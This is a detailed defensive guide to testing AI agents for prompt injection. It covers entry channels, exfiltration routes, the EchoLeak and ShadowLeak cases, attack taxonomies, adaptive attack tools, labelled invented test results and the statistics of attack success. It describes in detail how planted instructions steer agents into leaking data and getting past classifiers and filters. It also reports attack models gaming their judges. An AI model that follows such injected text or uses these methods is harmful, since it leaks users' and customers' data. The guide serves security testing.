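| Images | Whoever supplies them | Words in a photograph or screenshot |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | Changes made after someone approved the tool |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the system has saved | Notes from before the sale |
| Other agents | Anyone who can influence those agents | Instructions that survive in a summary |

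Prompt injections have already reached AI assistants through some of these channels. Microsoft (2026) describes calendar invitations containing hostile instructions, which Google's Gemini read when the user asked an innocuous question. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that companies hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opened an assistant with a request to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft (2025) warns that a tool can change after a user has approved it, so testers should save each tool's description and compare it with later versions.

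*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises several model vendors' published rules about which text a model should obey. These rules rank most tool descriptions above the user's own chat message, but give no authority to tool descriptions that arrive through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Text from the other channels in the table also has no authority, nor does text that the user pastes or quotes in the chat. Testers should therefore try pasted text separately from typed requests.

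The ways out need the same attention:

- **Tools** can send mail, change records or write to a public page.
- **Links** can carry data in the web address, which reaches the attacker if the user clicks.
- **Loaded images** work the same way without a click, as in Windsurf.
- **Messages** can give data directly to the attacker, or send a fraudulent link to colleagues from a sender they trust.
- **Stored memory** can keep data or instructions until a later conversation.

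Microsoft (2025) also describes covert channels. If an attacker can see whether an agent used a certain tool, the agent can reveal one yes-or-no fact by using it or not. This method is slow, so most buyers can test the direct routes first.

### Goals that a program can check

Ten ways in and five ways out make 50 pairs, although few systems have all of them. For each pair that exists, the testers write down what an attacker could gain, in terms specific enough for a program to check. One example is "An email from a stranger makes the agent send another customer's record to that stranger."

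The testers use a mailbox they control as the attacker's. An invented customer's record contains a unique string, and the attack succeeds if that string arrives in the mailbox. The program should also flag any other contact with the attacker's test addresses, because an agent might change the string by encoding or translating the record.

Deciding whether an attack succeeded sometimes takes judgement, such as when the goal is to make a chatbot give misleading advice. Testers often use a language model as the judge, but it makes mistakes. In *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), a second model re-judged 178 attempts and agreed with the first on whether harm had occurred in 92% of them. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, the second judge found harm that the first had missed. A person should therefore read a sample of the attacks marked as failures, as well as the successes.

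The check also has to cover the system's stated reasons, not just its final decision. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested language models that screen job applicants and hid instructions in some of the résumés. The stated reasons could stop matching the evidence even when the decision stayed the same, so a program that compared only the decisions would have counted those attacks as harmless.

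### Ordinary tasks, fixed attacks, adaptive attacks

Testers first run ordinary tasks on the copy of the system, because a broken copy looks secure. If its mail tool doesn't work, every attempt to steal data by email will fail. The ordinary run also shows whether the agent does what an attacker would want even when there is no attack. An agent that routinely cc's every address it finds in a letter has a problem other than prompt injection.

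The results also help in judging repairs later. An agent that refuses every request would resist every attack, so Dingeto and Leeney count a defence as successful only if the attack fails and the agent still completes the user's task.

Next, the testers run a fixed set of known attacks. These take little effort to run, and because the text never changes, the team can compare results before and after a repair. However, vendors may have trained their models on the same attacks, so a system that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones.

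In an adaptive attack, the testers read what the agent did, work out why it didn't comply and change the injected text. The attack program AutoPI follows a similar order. It tries one fixed attack, then many techniques, and then revises the attacks that failed.

The testers must restore the copy to its original state between attempts. Otherwise, text that attempt 12 left in memory or in a mail thread could cause the success recorded for attempt 13.

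### Did the model obey, did the tool allow it, and did anyone notice?

In a successful attack, the model usually requests something it shouldn't, a tool carries out the request, and nobody notices. These three failures need different repairs.

Testers can check the tool without the model. They run a short script under the agent's own account that requests the record of a customer the agent has no reason to look up. If the tool returns the record, only the model's good behaviour protects it. This check takes minutes and usually gives the same result each time, whereas a model may refuse 19 times and comply on the twentieth. Microsoft similarly distinguishes deterministic defences, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed.

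To test the monitoring, the testers agree with one manager not to warn the security staff. They carry out a successful attack in the copy, whose logs go to the usual alarm system, and wait to see whether anyone responds. If nobody does, they check whether the attack was logged, which shows whether the alarm or the logging needs to be improved.

In 2025, researchers found a flaw called *ShadowLeak* in OpenAI's Deep Research agent. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a crafted email could make the agent search a user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained the stolen data. The request came from the service's computers, so the user's company might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real victims. If a supplier hosts an inherited agent, the buyer should ask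 whether the supplier records outgoing requests and will share those records.

### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files, and an attacker needed no account to exploit it. The official record of CVE-2025-32711, reproduced by the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), describes the flaw as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network.

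Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the route that researchers at Aim Security demonstrated:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business but contained instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer.
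4. The employee's application tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had three safeguards along this route. A classifier looked for injections in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule limited where images could come from. Aim Security found a way past each of them. Relying on the employee to spot the attack would not have helped much either, because they would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

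People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything, but the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the attacker's email. Testers who plant an email and wait may therefore see nothing happen. After planting it, they need to ask the questions that real employees ask.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by May, before the public announcement on 11 June. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is good evidence that this kind of attack can work in a widely used product, but there is no known theft. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. In its score, Microsoft assumed that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could also alter some data.

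Microsoft repaired Copilot, so its users didn't have to do anything. A buyer that inherits an in-house assistant with the same weakness has to find and repair it alone. One repair may not be enough. GCVE (2025) lists another information-disclosure flaw in Copilot that Microsoft published four months later.

### The six classes of PIAtlas

An attacker can word the same request in many ways, so testers need a way to tell whether 500 attacks are really different. Damianakis and Psounis built PIAtlas for this purpose. It sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the channel or the goal, and has 34 techniques in six classes.

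Each class corresponds to a decision a model makes before acting on an instruction. These decisions simplify the model's behaviour and don't refer to separate parts inside it.

| Decision | Class | What the attacker changes | Defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the text say? | Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | Decode the text before checking it |
| Where does it come from? | Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Mark outside text clearly |
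| Is it an instruction, and does it outrank the others? | Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Train the model to rank instructions by source |
| Is there a good reason to comply? | Social engineering | The reason given | Verify claims of authority outside the conversation |
| What situation does the request belong to? | Scenario framing | The supposed world, role or mode | Limit the roles the model may adopt |
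| What form should the response take? | Output coercion | The required form of the answer | Check the output before it leaves |

Most attacks combine classes. The median attack template in the benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled used two classes and three techniques.

Popular test sets miss some classes of attack. AgentDojo's attack templates include no scenario framing or output coercion, and the templates in InjecAgent, another benchmark, consist almost entirely of instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. A seller that reports good results on either benchmark has shown little about how the system handles the other classes.

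People who attack a defended system seem to choose different techniques from people who write benchmarks. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest against a simulated mail assistant with live defences, 69% of the sampled attacks used obfuscation, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates. Social engineering appeared in 67% of the attacks and 29% of the templates. Only about 2% of the submissions to this contest and a similar one succeeded, so these percentages show what people tried, which may differ from what worked.

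A sensible plan is to try several attacks from each class through every important channel, then adapt the most promising ones. Translation is a form of obfuscation, so the tests should include other languages even if all the customers speak English.

A team that tried all six classes in the chat window but tested no other channel would still miss an injection in an attached file. Damianakis and Psounis also examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that none used more than three classes. In many of them, what mattered was how the attacker got the text in or the data out.

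### System prompts, other customers' data, memory and long conversations

**System-prompt disclosure.** The testers put a unique string in the copy's system prompt and try to make the model reveal it. They also compare replies with the prompt, since a model may paraphrase it and leave out the string. A leak is harmful if the prompt contains something like a password or the largest permitted discount, rather than just a request to be polite. The buyer can read the prompt on the first day and remove any secrets, which is more reliable than training the model not to reveal them.

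To test whether one user can access another's data, the testers create two fictional customers, each with their own marked records. They then sign in as one customer and try to get the other's data through the chat, by email and through a direct request to the tool.

Testers should also try requests that the system ought to accept. In a hiring system, for example, an administrator may be allowed to waive a requirement that an ordinary recruiter can't. Roy and colleagues gave the model each user's permissions and clearly separated the résumés from the instructions. Compliance with unauthorised staff requests fell from about 65% to 1%, and compliance with instructions hidden in résumés fell from about 96% to below 6%. The controls worked better on some models than others. Even 1% is too high for access to private records, so the application, not the model, should enforce the permissions.

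To test persistent memory, the testers plant a note in one conversation, then start a new conversation as the same user and another as a different user. If the note affects the second user, one attacker could reach every customer. The testers then delete the note and check that its effect has gone, because a copy may survive in a summary or a search index.

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads a request over several messages that each look innocent. *Transient Turn Injection* (Rayhan and Jahan, 2026) describes a version that spreads the request over separate sessions, so a filter that checks each message on its own may never check the whole request. PIAtlas treats the sequence of messages as a matter of delivery rather than as a class of attack. A test report that covers every PIAtlas class may therefore include no multi-turn attacks, and the buyer has to ask whether they were tested.

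### The insurer's claims assistant

The claims assistant, which answers customers' mail without approval, ranked first among the insurer's four systems. The following results are invented to show how the procedure works.

The code words show that the assistant reads email text, attached documents and words in photographs. File names never reach the model, so the testers leave them out of the test. They choose four goals and make 20 attempts for each combination of goal and input type, or 240 in all. The table gives the number of successes out of 20 for each combination.

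| Where the attacker's text is | Another customer's record reaches the test mailbox | A reply promises an unapproved payment | The system prompt appears in a reply | The text affects a later conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Attached document | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attack in the last column succeeded, even though the assistant has no memory feature, because the mailbox acted as a memory that nobody had listed. The assistant had quoted part of the attachment in its reply. When the customer wrote again, the assistant read the whole thread, including its own quotation.

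The most serious finding is the leak of another customer's record. The team writes it up so that someone who wasn't there can reproduce it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A stranger can obtain a customer's claim record by emailing the assistant an attachment |
| Version | Model, system prompt and tools as copied at closing |
| What the attacker needs | The public claims address and the victim's policy number |
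| Type of attack | Indirect; instruction manipulation and structural spoofing; full text in restricted storage |
| Expected behaviour | The assistant looks up only the sender's record |
| Result | The marked record reached the test mailbox in 4 of 20 attempts |
| Model | Requested the wrong record in 6 of 20 attempts |
| Tool | Returned the record all 6 times, and again when a script asked for it directly |
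| Monitoring | No alert; the log shows the lookup but not which email led to it |
| Evidence | Planted file, tool log, received messages and run numbers |
| Repair | Let the tool return only records that belong to the verified sender |
| Retest | The model made 9 wrong requests in 40 attempts; the tool refused all 9 |

The test log needs separate entries for the model and the tool. In the retest, the model follows the attacker's instructions about as often as before, but the tool's restriction now keeps the customer record from being sent out. If the team had logged only successful thefts, it might conclude that the model had become safe and later connect it to a tool without the restriction.

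Anyone can forge the sender's address on an email, so the insurer needs another way to verify the sender, such as a login, before the tool releases a record.

The team also repeats its 30 ordinary tasks, and two that used to work now fail. Both involve married couples who share a policy but have separate customer records. The tool needs an exception for joint policies, and it should use the policy database to confirm who shares a policy. If it relied on the email, an attacker could claim to be married to the victim.

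### AgentRedBench: attacks through business software

AgentRedBench tests agents that use ordinary business software. Dingeto and Leeney, of the software company StackOne, built simulated versions of 24 services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each of 215 scenarios, a user makes a legitimate request, and the agent finds an attacker's text in data such as a customer note or calendar entry. A language model writes a new attack for each run and can revise it, with up to five attempts in total.

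The attacks avoid obvious commands and exploit details that the user's request leaves unspecified. For example, a user asks the agent to email a summary to an account's owner, and a note in the account gives a false address for such summaries. Other attacks change the content of a message or put the attacker's link in the agent's answer.

With no added defence, attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, with the other six models in between. These figures include partial successes, such as a message that went to the wrong address but lacked some of the expected content.

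The rates are much higher than a random set of scenarios would give. The researchers started with 1,731 candidates and kept only those in which an attack had at least partly succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. If they kept every such scenario, attacks worked against Haiku in only about 12% of the original candidates, compared with 79.5% of the final set. The researchers also attribute the 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet to better alignment training, but choosing scenarios that Haiku had failed weakens that conclusion.

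Testing each connection separately would miss attacks that enter through one service and cause harm in another. In 50 further scenarios of this kind, attacks succeeded against Haiku in 68%. Two types of attack had success rates of only 0% to 2% on every model because the user had set an explicit limit, such as "update ONLY the description". Precise requests may therefore be an easy form of protection, although an attacker who knows the limit can choose a different type of attack.

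Dingeto and Leeney also trained a small filter that checks each tool's output before the agent reads it. In scenarios where attacks had worked without the filter, it reduced the success rate from about 87% to 11%. They replayed the same attacks for this comparison, so the result may not hold against an attacker who revises the text to get past the filter.

### PI-Hunter: finding instructions that are already there

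Most tests measure whether a new attack would work. A buyer also needs to know whether someone planted instructions in the seller's documents or mail before the sale. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues at Google and Michigan State University, 2026) describes a program that uses the agent itself to look for such text.

PI-Hunter lists the agent's tools and the sources they can read. For each suspicious source, it writes an ordinary request that should make the agent open the source and quote or summarise what it finds. A language model examines every step the agent took for signs that the agent encountered a hidden instruction. PI-Hunter uses the results to write better requests. When it finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that injection so later rounds search elsewhere.

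The researchers planted injections in AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, and compared PI-Hunter with an attacking agent that had no such plan. The table shows the share of poisoned sources each found in AgentDojo for the hardest kind of injection.

| Agent's model and defence | Comparison agent | PI-Hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no defence | 26% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 35% | 48% |
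| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the PIGuard filter | 15% | 30% |

PI-Hunter was better in every row, but with the older model it still missed about half of the poisoned sources, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the documents are clean. About one in five of the sources it reported in that test was not poisoned. The researchers have not tried it on live systems, where the documents are more varied and change while the search is running.

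A filter that stops the agent from reacting to an injection also hides the injection from PI-Hunter, although the text is still in the document. A buyer who wants to find planted text should probably run the search with the filters off. Because the agent may obey what it finds, the search would have to run in an isolated copy of the system that has the real documents but imitation tools, and that very few people can access.

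Searching the preserved files directly for invisible text and for sentences addressed to an AI can cover documents the agent never opens. PI-Hunter, however, may detect an instruction that contains no suspicious words.

### Open testing tools

No open tool can carry out the whole procedure. The best-known general tools are garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, and researchers publish others with their papers.

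| Tool | Who is behind it | What it is good for | What it cannot test by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning a model or chatbot with many known attacks | What a custom agent's tools actually do |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Building adaptive and multi-turn attacks in code | The seller's own channels, until someone writes the connections |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, which announced its purchase in March 2026 | Tests that developers repeat after each change | Channels that nobody has listed in its settings |
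| AgentDojo | Academic researchers | Comparing models and defences on the same simulated tasks | The buyer's agent, with its own prompts and permissions |
| AutoPI | University of Southern California | Trying every PIAtlas technique and revising the failures | Which channel to attack, and words in images |
| AgentRedBench | StackOne | Attacks that pass through business software | Direct injection and tampered models |

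AgentRedBench's code and service descriptions are public, but StackOne keeps the 215 scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them. A buyer can use the code to write its own scenarios. AutoPI also requires some work, because someone has to write a small program to connect it to each new system. Damianakis and Psounis know of no public code for some of the strongest attackers, including OpenAI's GPT-Red, so a buyer's own tests will probably be weaker than those of a large AI company.

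A company with little time could start by running garak or Promptfoo on the public chatbot, which has few channels. The claims assistant needs more work, because the team has to plant text in attachments and check what arrives in a mailbox. PyRIT would suit a team that can write code. A few dozen carefully chosen manual attacks may be more useful than thousands sent through the wrong channel.

Tools that use a language model to write attacks may leak the system prompt, the agent's replies and details of its tools to the company that hosts the attacking model. Damianakis and Psounis ran their tool on their own computers with an open model, and a buyer testing a confidential system can do the same.

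## How many attacks are enough, and what does a pass prove?

In the invented test of the insurer's claims assistant, 20 malicious emails failed to extract another customer's record. An attacker can send far more than 20 emails, so the insurer needs to know how often such an attack might succeed. How well the test can estimate that rate depends on how many attempts the testers made and how they chose them.

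### Repeated attempts and the rule of three

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. A single attack fails with probability 1 − p, and k attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

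| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

Testers have the opposite problem. They have seen n attacks fail and none succeed, and want to know how high p could still be. The usual answer is the 95% upper bound, the rate at which n attacks in a row would fail only 5% of the time. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper bound is about 1% after 300 attempts without a success, and about 14% after the insurer's 20 emails.

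The same equation gives the number of attempts needed to find a rare weakness. If the true success rate is 0.5%, testers need 598 attempts (ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) = 597.6, rounded up) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Testers need to make many more attempts than they expect from an attacker. If the true success rate is at the upper bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose the insurer expects an attacker to send at most 100 emails before someone notices, and wants the chance of any success to stay below 5%. The success rate per email must then be below about 0.05%. To demonstrate that, testers need about 5,840 attempts without a success, or about 58 for each email the attacker might send.

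Automated attackers can work on that scale. Damianakis and Psounis made about 305,000 attempts in 23 hours on five graphics processors, using an open model and short simulated tasks. An agent that spends ten minutes on each claim would take far longer to test. For an attack goal as serious as stealing customer records, adding a rule that makes the tool refuse the request usually takes less work than running thousands of extra attempts.

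### Why the attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an attack's wording can greatly change that chance. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, with differently worded requests for the same data leak. For one kind of attack, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the wording, averaging 52%. Another framing always worked on GPT-4o but never on GPT-4o-mini.

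Suppose one of ten wordings always works and the other nine never do. The average success rate is 10%, so the formula gives an attacker who makes ten attempts a 65% chance, but an attacker who tries each wording once is certain to succeed. A tester who sends one of the other nine wordings 300 times will see no success, and the rule of three then applies only to that wording. Sending 30 wordings ten times each may also amount to only 30 trials if the model always responds to the same text in the same way, and the upper bound would then be about 10% instead of 1%.

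The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because some scenarios resist nearly every injection. Damianakis and Psounis ran a rival attack model called Climbing the Hill (CtH), which wrote 100 injections for each AgentDojo scenario in advance. The first injection succeeded in 42.6% of the scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally hard, ten injections would have broken more than 99% of them, but all 100 broke only 87.4%.

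An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so its next attempt can have a better chance. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) shows how OpenAI's attack model of the same name extracted a secret four-digit PIN by asking questions that narrowed the range. Random guessing could take thousands of attempts, while halving the possibilities with each question takes at most 14.

In a direct comparison with the same number of queries, an attacking model that saw the result of each attempt succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, especially when the number of queries was large.

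A few revisions can be enough to make a failed attack succeed. In *IterInject* (2026), researchers tried to make an agent built on the open model Qwen3.5-27B carry out harmful actions. Plain requests never worked. Revising them after each failure raised the success rate to 18%, while a better-written injection with no revisions succeeded 24% of the time. Combining the two raised the rate to 67%, with an average of fewer than three revisions per target.

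### What adaptive attackers did to the defences of 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) made the same point about twelve defences. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of them, but once attackers adapted, the rates were above 90% for most of the twelve, as Damianakis and Psounis recount. One that failed was Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. A seller that relied on such a defence in 2025 may have had good test results and still been easy to attack.

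In a large public competition in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models. Without specialised attack models, they got all 22 to break their rules for most of the tested behaviours, usually within 10 to 100 attempts.

A later competition run by the security company Gray Swan focused on indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and between 0.5% and 8.5% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

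The competition defined a successful attack fairly strictly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, emphasises concealment, meaning that the agent carries out the harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. An agent that sent the data and then told the user could therefore count as having resisted. That definition would be wrong for the claims assistant, because it answers mail without supervision and nobody would read its final reply in time.

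### Results from 2026

Newer models resist attacks much better in some tests, but results vary so widely that a single figure means little without the test conditions.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against defending models that were also learning, using about as much computing power as it uses for its largest rounds of final training. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time on average in the scenarios from Gray Swan's indirect-injection competition. GPT-5.6 did less well on sets of harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks kept out of its training, resisting between just over half and 89%, depending on the set.

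*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, gives a much higher rate for a version of the same model. PromptArmor hid attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and they succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 33.3% of test cases. PromptArmor ran its models at medium reasoning effort and OpenAI used high effort, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and attacks also differed. Both companies have an interest in the result, since OpenAI sells the model and PromptArmor sells protection.

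Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best of the 22 models in FrontierBreach, at 2.4%, with a 95% margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Gemini 4 Argon had 4.3%, with a margin of 2.9 points, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance. Grok 4.5 did worst, at 91.4%. A buyer whose inherited agent runs on a weak model may therefore gain more from changing the model than from spending months rewriting the system prompt.

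PromptArmor labels its results "k=5". All the published rates correspond to whole numbers out of 210, such as 21 for Claude Fable 5.2's 10.0%. That would fit either 42 scenarios attacked five times each or 210 scenarios attacked up to five times each. In the first case, the rates would be per attempt, and the margins of error would probably be too small because five attempts at one scenario are not independent.

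*ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), from another security company, had worse results. It tested eight models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every frontier model failed in most of them. The choice of scenarios can produce a gap like this, because a benchmark that keeps only scenarios where attacks have already worked, as AgentRedBench did, will give high attack success rates.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time, applied to 14 models. A buyer can do the same on a small scale by changing only the model and keeping the prompt, tools and attacks the same.

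Defences added around a model have also performed poorly in recent tests. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small attack model on only 100 question-answering examples and used it against eight defences on 13 sets of tasks, with ten injections for each case. No defence both resisted the attacks and left the system as useful as before.

Developers' safety documents increasingly report the number of attempts. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, attacks on computer use succeeded 8% of the time with one attempt and 50% with unlimited attempts. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, reports a 0% success rate in coding tasks. Both computer-use figures are for the model with all its safeguards on, and a seller could honestly quote either.

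Anthropic warns in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 that fixed sets of known attacks can provide "a false sense of security". It also reports that, because of a training mistake, early versions that had learned to recognise injections in tool results became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted. Testing only injections in tool results would have made those versions look like an improvement.

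| Test and target | What the rate counts | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor: GPT-6 Astra | Test cases | k = 5 | 7.6% |
| PromptArmor: Claude Fable 5.2 | Test cases | k = 5 | 10.0% |
| Wallace and colleagues: GPT-5.6 | Average across attempts | Repeated, with feedback | Below 4% |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.6, computer use | Attacks, with safeguards on | 1, then unlimited | 8%, then 50% |
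| Damianakis and Psounis: Claude Haiku 5.5 | Scenarios broken at least once | Up to 529 | 6.2% |
| Damianakis and Psounis: Qwen3.6-35B | Scenarios broken at least once | Up to 529 | 42.9% |

The last two rows show that a fixed test can understate the difference between two models. One standard injection, tried once, succeeded in 4.1% of scenarios against Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller current models, and 10.4% against Qwen. With hundreds of revised attempts, the attack succeeded in two more of Haiku's 97 scenarios, while Qwen's rate quadrupled. The Haiku test used a sample of the scenarios, so the comparison is approximate.

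Comparing models fairly also requires attacks that aren't tailored to any one of them. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan inserted attacks into 85 recorded agent sessions and had Beam continue each one from that point. Gray Swan had trained its attack program, Shade, against Claude models. Another model could therefore look safer than Claude just because the attacks were fitted to Claude, and the report advises caution about such comparisons.

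### Technique coverage: how many different attacks work?

An attacker who reuses one trick in every scenario can have a high success rate and still reveal only one weakness. Technique coverage measures variety, as the share of known ways of building an injection that succeed at least once against the target. Damianakis and Psounis measure it against the 34 techniques in PIAtlas, which they divide into 132 sub-techniques.

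Their program AutoPI searches in three stages:

1. It tries one fixed injection.
2. A language model writes a new injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, adapted to the user's task and the attacker's goal.
3. The same model rewrites each failed injection up to three times without changing the sub-technique. Before each rewrite, it reads a record of the agent's actions and diagnoses the failure, for example that the agent treated the text as data.

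This allows up to 1 + 132 + 396 = 529 attempts per scenario, though AutoPI normally stops at the first success. It can also skip the second stage and use its attempts to rewrite the fixed injection.

The table compares the attackers on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B. For the success rates, every attacker had the same compute limit, which included training. The coverage figures come from longer runs.

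| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| CtH, trained in advance | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one strong injection | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner, trained in advance | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, all sub-techniques | 42.9% | 31 |
| One fixed injection | 10.4% | 5 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search but used a narrower range of techniques. More than 99% of its successful injections included a claim to some kind of authority. If the buyer added a filter that caught such claims, CtH's success rate might collapse, and the system would look repaired. AutoPI also found successful injections that such a filter could miss, including one written entirely in French for a travel task.

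This comparison favors AutoPI, which builds its attacks from the same list used to measure coverage. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also measured the variety of the injections without using the list. On the scenarios that the fixed injection didn't break, AutoPI's injections were the most varied. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's were about as varied by one measure and more varied by another. On a second benchmark with only 41 scenarios, PIMiner's successful injections used more techniques when the researchers compared equal numbers of successes. AutoPI's lead is therefore convincing on AgentDojo but less so elsewhere.

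Coverage matters for a pass because an attacker needs only one technique that works. If C is the set of all classes of attack, S is the set that the testers tried, and R is the system's resistance to the best attack in a class, then

min R over S ≥ min R over C

A test overstates a system's resistance whenever it leaves out the class of attack the system resists least. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon gives an example from another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts broke 40% of the scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to faking a new turn in the conversation, the attacker broke 64%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't explore it thoroughly.

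*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found the same conflict between success and variety. One component of its program looks for new weaknesses, and another develops promising attacks. Each combination of harm, method and entry point counts as a unique vulnerability.

| Components used | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Developing known attacks only | 45.5% | 24 |
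| Looking for new ones only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A buyer choosing between the first two by success rate would pick the one that missed more than two-thirds of what the other found.

The choice of defence can also depend on the measure used. The filter PIGuard reduced ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while a defence called MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But MELON eliminated more of the unique vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with PIGuard's 12.5%. Neither reduced the number of methods that worked.

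Older attack programs succeeded in less than 1% of tests on the same agents. He et al. take this as evidence that revising the injected text alone no longer works on current models. However, ASPIRE also chose the attacker's goal and the user's request, while the older programs had to work with fixed ones. ASPIRE could switch from a hard goal to an easier one, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement in attacking skill. That freedom is useful to a buyer because a real attacker can also choose an easier goal.

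Repetition among the attacks used to retrain a model can also make the retraining less effective. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH. They ran two attack programs against the same small model, then retrained it separately on each program's successful attacks, 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer. Against three new attacks, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. In its worst result, 19 of 40 tasks were hijacked, compared with 11 for the other version.

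The researchers think many of PISmith's attacks were rewordings of a few tricks. A difference of eight tasks could be chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried. If a seller says its agent learned from thousands of successful attacks, the buyer should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

### When the judge or the scanner is wrong

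The arithmetic also holds only if the testers count successes correctly. Suppose 5 of 1,000 attempts actually succeed. An automated judge that catches 80% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures will report about 24 successes, of which only 4 are real. Someone who reads all 24 can remove the false alarms but won't find the success that the judge missed.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the judge misses some successful attacks. If the judge catches a share s of them, the rule of three becomes 3/(s × n). With a judge that catches 80%, 300 attempts without a reported success give an upper bound of 1.25% instead of 1%.

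Simple text matching can miss a leak that the agent has encoded, and it can also count a failed attack as a success. *第二週回顧* (Eric, 2026), a practitioner's report on 50 test runs, describes a model that quoted the attacker's marker while refusing an attack. A search for the marker would have counted that refusal as a successful attack.

Attack models can learn to exploit the judge instead of the target. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system prompt banned Unicode symbols and pictograms. An attack model prompted the target to answer in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues found that attack models often exploited such ambiguous cases. They also replayed the human-written attacks from the indirect-injection competition against GPT-5.6 and got one apparent success, which a human reviewer found to be a grading error.

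To avoid false successes, He and colleagues count an attack as successful only if a program confirms that the harmful action happened and the session record connects it to the injected text. A language model helps interpret complicated sessions but cannot confirm a vulnerability without the program's check.

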